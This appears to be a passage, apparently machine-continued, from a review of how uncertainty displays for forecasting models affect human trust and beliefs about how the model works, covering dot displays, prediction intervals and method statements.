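The correction had small or inconclusive effects on trust. It also creates a new problem for an overseer, who would count 70 dots when the model had calculated 85%. If the model is well calibrated, candidates with 70 dots will win about 85% of the time, and someone who checks the display against past results will conclude that the model is badly wrong. The team told readers in a note that the displayed standard deviation was about twice the model's, but readers have to notice and understand this fairly technical sentence to interpret the display correctly.

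### Remedies for beliefs about the mechanism

None of the experiments on these remedies tested whether the remedy changed people's explanations of how a forecasting model works. The closest studies looked at beliefs about other kinds of causes. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) examined how charts affect people's explanations of differences between social groups, and found that hiding the variation within each group can encourage stereotyping. In Kim and colleagues' study of medical answers, changing the wording of an AI system's uncertainty changed what people thought had caused the uncertainty. The design of a display can therefore affect beliefs about causes, but neither study tested a way to correct a false belief about a model.

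The remedies with the strongest evidence may do little to correct false beliefs about how a model works. Switching from a confidence interval to a prediction interval shows an engineer how much single outcomes vary, but not whether the model uses a formula or searches an archive. Replacing 70 coloured figures with "a 70% chance" might stop the engineer imagining 70 broken motors, but it doesn't explain how the model works. A label on each figure would help if the figures caused the false belief, but would probably do nothing for someone who already assumed that the model looks up old cases.

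The last of the five designs, a statement of method, is the least tested. For an overseer, the most useful kind probably includes a consequence, such as "This number comes from a formula that depends heavily on the vibration sensor. If the sensor is loose, ignore the number." An engineer could follow that advice without understanding the formula, so a test should also include a problem the note doesn't mention, such as a motor running hotter than any in the records.
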